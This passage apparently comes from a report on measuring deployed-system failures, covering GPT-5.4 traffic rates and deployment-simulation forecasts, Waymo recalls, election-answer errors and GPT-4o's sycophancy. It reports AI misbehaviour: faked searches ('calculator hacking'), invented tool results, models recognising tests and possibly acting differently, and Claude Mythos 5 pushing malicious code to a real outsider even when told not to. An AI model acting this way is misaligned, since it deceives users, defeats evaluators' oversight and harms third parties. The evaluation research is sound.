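GPT-5.4's failure rate for self-harm is about 350 times as high on the challenging prompts as in traffic. Much of that gap exists because most conversations don't involve self-harm. In October 2025, about 50 messages in 100,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, while GPT-5 gave about 5.6 unsafe replies on self-harm per 100,000 turns that autumn. If all the unsafe replies were answers to those messages, about one in nine of the messages would have received an unsafe reply. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover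 different groups of users and the grader's false flags count as failures. But a person in crisis probably receives unsafe replies at a far higher rate than the overall one in 18,000.

The results in the last two columns can also change differently between models. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, yet its failure rate in traffic was only slightly lower than its predecessor's. On extremism, failures in traffic rose more than fivefold, but the challenging prompts couldn't detect the change because both models had perfect scores on them.

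Traffic rates also have sampling error. If the self-harm figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 700,000 turns, it is based on about 26 unsafe replies, and its 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The apparent improvement from 5.0 to 3.7 could therefore be due to chance.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Traffic data normally arrive only after release. Williams and colleagues get an earlier estimate with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a sample of recent conversations with the current model, delete the model's last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. They grade the replacements and use the failure rate as a forecast. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

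For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 turns.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
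| Presenting facts the model knew to be false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the GPT-5 series, so a true rate of 10 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Replaying correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21.

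Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the method and filed new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they also corrected errors in the comparison figures, so the final comparison is not a strict test of predictions made in advance.

Replaying predicted whether a failure would become more or less common better than the challenging prompts did. In the 13 cases where the rate in traffic changed by at least 1.5-fold, replaying got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed. Across all 27 comparable cases, replaying was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

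It was harder to beat the simpler forecast that nothing will change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations came closer to the observed rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and was no better overall on the planned statistical score. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favours replaying, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. Developers still have a reason to replay conversations, since a forecast of no change can never predict a new problem.

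Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with the private conversations to 2.44-fold with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result is modest, but outsiders can run the same test on other companies' models.

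### The same prompts in a different setting

Why was the forecast for calculator hacking so far off? Let *r*(A → B) be the failure rate when model A replies to prompts that users sent to model B, and let *r*(A) be model A's actual rate in use. The error for GPT-5.4 then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4)/*r*(5.4 → 5.2) = [*r*(5.4)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4 → 5.2)].

The first factor measures the effect of the setting by comparing the same model on the same kind of prompts in real use and in a replay. The second comes from changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

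They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the replays and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search returns different results a month later and a coding agent's next step depends on files that may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

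For coding agents, the researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and examples of earlier tool results. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked this extra material and 49.5% when the model had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

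### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and flag those it judged to be tests. It flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replays and 99% to 100% of conventional tests. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests to create a file called solution.py.

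Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the task. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. Nearly all the test runs in which it wrote this came from one test about sabotaging safety research. In several of the other tests, it never wrote that it might be being tested.

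These figures show how often a model recognises a test, but not how much that changes its behaviour. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the evidence about whether the situation is real while keeping the task the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning described the person as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting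 real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (95% interval 10% to 36%). The model had internet access in this test and lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary users.

Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and unrelated to the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

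A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers suggest the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing in it is real. The experiment also shows a weakness of tests made up only of questions, because a model can correctly answer that an action is wrong and then take it during a long task.

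Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that this might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models considered it much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

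The percentage could instead overstate the danger from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that the tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real people.

### One chatbot, two interfaces

Safeguards can also differ between the interface testers use and the one most people use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services answered voters' questions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the nonprofit and Gardner report 151,872 answers so far, covering 63 closely contested races.

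McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About 14% of answers on how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

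Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were comparable. Both statements could be true. If each interface had given 300 answers, error rates of 33% and 28% might well look comparable, because the difference would have a standard error of almost four percentage points. Testing both interfaces with the same questions on the same day would give a clearer answer.

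Even if Anthropic is right, the errors matter to people who use Claude through other companies' applications, which use the developer interface. OpenAI's traffic sample also leaves out that kind of use. The 14% is an average over test answers, so to represent voters it would need reweighting by the number of people who ask each service each kind of question.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the logs

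The voting errors are a good example of harm that traffic monitoring can miss. A grader without the correct registration deadline will pass a polite, fluent reply that gives the wrong one. The voter may not discover the mistake until they reach the polling station, and the conversation log won't record the consequences.

In a 2026 follow-up to its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages. Graders for deception often also depend on the model's written reasoning. For instance, to count a false statement as deliberate, OpenAI's grader checks the reasoning for signs that the model knew it was false. If future models reason less openly, the measured rate of deception could fall while the deception continues.

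Traffic can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns, assuming that the search detects any kind that appears at least ten times. A failure just below that limit would occur almost 2,900 times in a day of 100 million turns.

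The limit also applies only to how people used ChatGPT during those two weeks in March 2026. In earlier deployments, failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's system prompt updates may explain part of this. A new tool or a major news event can change what people ask, and old conversations contain no examples of uses that a more capable model will make possible.

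Very rare failures are usually missing from both traffic samples and replays. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

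## Recalls and outages in which one fault struck many times

When thousands of cars run the same program, they all share its faults. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to file a recall report with NHTSA, describing the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the remedy. Waymo filed such reports about school buses in December 2025, flooded roads in May 2026 and freeway construction zones in June 2026. In each one, it estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles had the defect. The remedies were changes to software, maps and operating rules, so no car had to go to a workshop.

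### Cars that set off before the school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this behaviour before. A release dated August 20 then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

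The new software was in wide use by mid-September, and the recall covered 3,067 cars. The first known event came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on November 14, and of no collisions. On October 30 it decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and updated the cars in stages between November 5 and 17.

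An average over all driving would have hidden the fault. About nine weeks of driving by 3,067 cars is roughly 27,600 car-weeks, and 99.96% of those passed without a citation for this behaviour. The crash rate would not have shown the fault at all. A more useful denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus, which the filing does not give. Twelve citations would be a rate of 0.1% if there were 12,000 such meetings, but 10% if there were 120. Citations also undercount violations, since the September 22 event did not lead to a citation.

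### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The update took twelve days to reach every car, so a car involved in a November incident may not have had the update yet. The district had documented 19 incidents by the time NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)).

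An incident on January 12, 2026 certainly came after the fix, but it had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. A count of cars passing school buses would include this event with the earlier ones, but correcting how the software handled blocked buses could not have prevented a person's wrong answer.

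On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was also much longer, so most violations could fall there even if the fix reduced the weekly rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA's count ran until early November 2026, it also covered about 40 school weeks after the fix. Suppose there were 100 violations and the fleet stayed the same size. The weekly rate would have fallen by 77% if 49 came before the fix and 51 after, but doubled if 10 came before and 90 after.

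Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### One car in flood water

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

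One event is very little evidence about a rate. The exact 95% interval for the expected number of such events runs from 0.03 to 5.6, a factor of about 220, and nobody has published how often the cars encountered flooded roads. But Waymo had good reason to act on the event. Another Waymo car in the same place would probably have done the same thing because it had the same software, whereas one human driver going into flood water is weak evidence about what 3,790 other drivers would do.

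On the day of the event, Waymo changed the cars' operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The cars therefore encounter flooded roads less often, but the chance that a car drives into the water when it encounters one is unchanged. The protection depends on accurate predictions of where floods will occur. Later in May, SFist (2026) reported a further suspension of service connected with flooded areas. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed its report, and NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the remedy.

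### Thirteen events on three days

The freeway recall covered 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

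Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. The list has no events on 35 of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, although the average is about one every three days. The seven events on May 18 are not independent evidence about a failure rate, because the cars were running the same software in similar conditions.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again on May 19, after the Bay Area events. Waymo's first recall report to NHTSA, on June 17, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended report of July 2, the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began installing it on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had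 updated every driverless car by June 29.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars again entered closed lanes, eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars. As of late November, it was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

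The 11 autumn events took place over 40 days, so they were about as frequent as the 13 in spring. The June software did not eliminate the problem, but we can't tell from these counts whether it reduced the rate, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and neither filing gives the number of closures the cars passed correctly. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. They would not affect its published comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes and leaves out freeways.

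### Seven thousand dark signals and one queue

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, which delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. In that account, Waymo does not say how many cars had to wait or for how long.

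Suppose that cars cross *N* dark signals an hour and ask for help at a share *r* of them, and that the assistants can answer *c* requests an hour. If *Nr* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by about

*Nr* − *c*

requests every hour. The table uses invented figures for two outages.

| | Small outage | Large outage |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals crossed per hour | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that lead to a request | 10% | 10% |
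| Requests per hour | 20 | 100 |
| Requests the assistants can answer per hour | 90 | 90 |
| Requests waiting after three hours | almost none | 30 |
| Wait before an assistant takes a new request | almost none | 20 minutes |

The cars are equally good at crossing dark signals in both outages, and every crossing may end safely. A car that blocks an intersection for 20 minutes and then crosses without a collision still counts as a success. With a limit on waiting time, that run would be a failure, but a test would produce such a wait only if many cars asked for help at once. A million tests of one car at one dark signal would never produce the queue, because it forms when many cars need the same assistants. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, as one would expect when the assistants have time to spare.

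Waymo does not give the number of attempts, so we also cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Even 7,000 successes in 7,000 independent attempts would only put an upper bound of 0.043% on the failure probability per signal.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. Some of the stopped cars were also blocking other Waymo cars. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

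Waymo planned to tell its cars about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, halving the share of crossings that lead to a request would reduce the load to 50 requests an hour and prevent the backlog. It would also remove some checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so the company would need evidence that the cars choose correctly without them.

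A fleet can also stop because of a fault in its own system. The Next Web reports that a malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 Baidu robotaxis frozen in traffic in Wuhan.

### An update that users preferred

A single fault in a language model can also affect many conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and could validate their doubts, feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

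The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree more often.

Before release, the update's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Because the A/B tests measured approval, which was part of the problem, testing more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version.

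The release began on April 24 and was complete the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, though not all of them used GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. OpenAI did not report how many answers were sycophantic. A count would have been hard to define, since excessive agreement can be slight in each answer and still present in a large share of them.

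### What a few events can establish

A single well-documented event proves that a failure is possible. If investigators also find the mechanism, they can work out which other units share the fault and what would trigger it. A percentage of safe runs can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish a defect in one car from a defect in all 3,067. Knowing the mechanism also helps testers design tests, such as, after the power cut, a simulation of hundreds of cars requesting help at the same time.

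Case reports give poor estimates of rates because they depend on who is looking. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing cars. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, but the difference could come from the number of cameras, buses or Waymo cars in each city. A place with no reports may have had violations that nobody recorded.

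A single case also cannot show that the system is worse than the alternative. In the January incident, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and only one was a Waymo. The Waymo had also been the first vehicle to stop. The incident is not evidence that Waymo's cars are better around school buses either, because it involved one bus on one morning. Axios reports that Waymo believes its November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Checking that would require counts of violations and of stopped buses encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same roads.

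The recalls are compatible with Waymo's finding that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet can crash less often overall and still have a fault that no careful human driver would share. Regulators still have reason to require a repair, because the lower crash rate does not depend on the fault.

### Sending one fix to every unit

Shared software also lets a company correct every unit in days or weeks. Waymo took twelve days to update how its 3,067 cars handle school buses, and no one could retrain that many human drivers in that time.

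| Case | First known event | First stopgap | Lasting change in every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | None listed | November 17, 2025 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction | April 11, 2026 | Restrictions after meetings that began April 20, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Release began April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | About April 29, 2025 |

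Finding the cause and writing the fix took longer than installing it. The school-bus correction was complete 56 days after the first known event, and the freeway software after 79 days. OpenAI could act much faster because it could return to an earlier version. The flood restrictions took effect within a day because they only limited where and when the cars could drive.

A company can also spread a new fault as quickly as a fix. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into thousands of cars within weeks. Companies can limit the damage by updating a small group first, but a small group may not reveal a rare fault. At a rate of about 12 citations in 27,600 car-weeks, a two-week trial with 300 cars would have had a 77% chance of producing no citation. Close monitoring improves the odds of catching a fault, since Waymo found its first school-bus event without a citation. A trial with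 many users can still miss a common fault, as OpenAI's A/B tests did, if it measures only whether people like the result.
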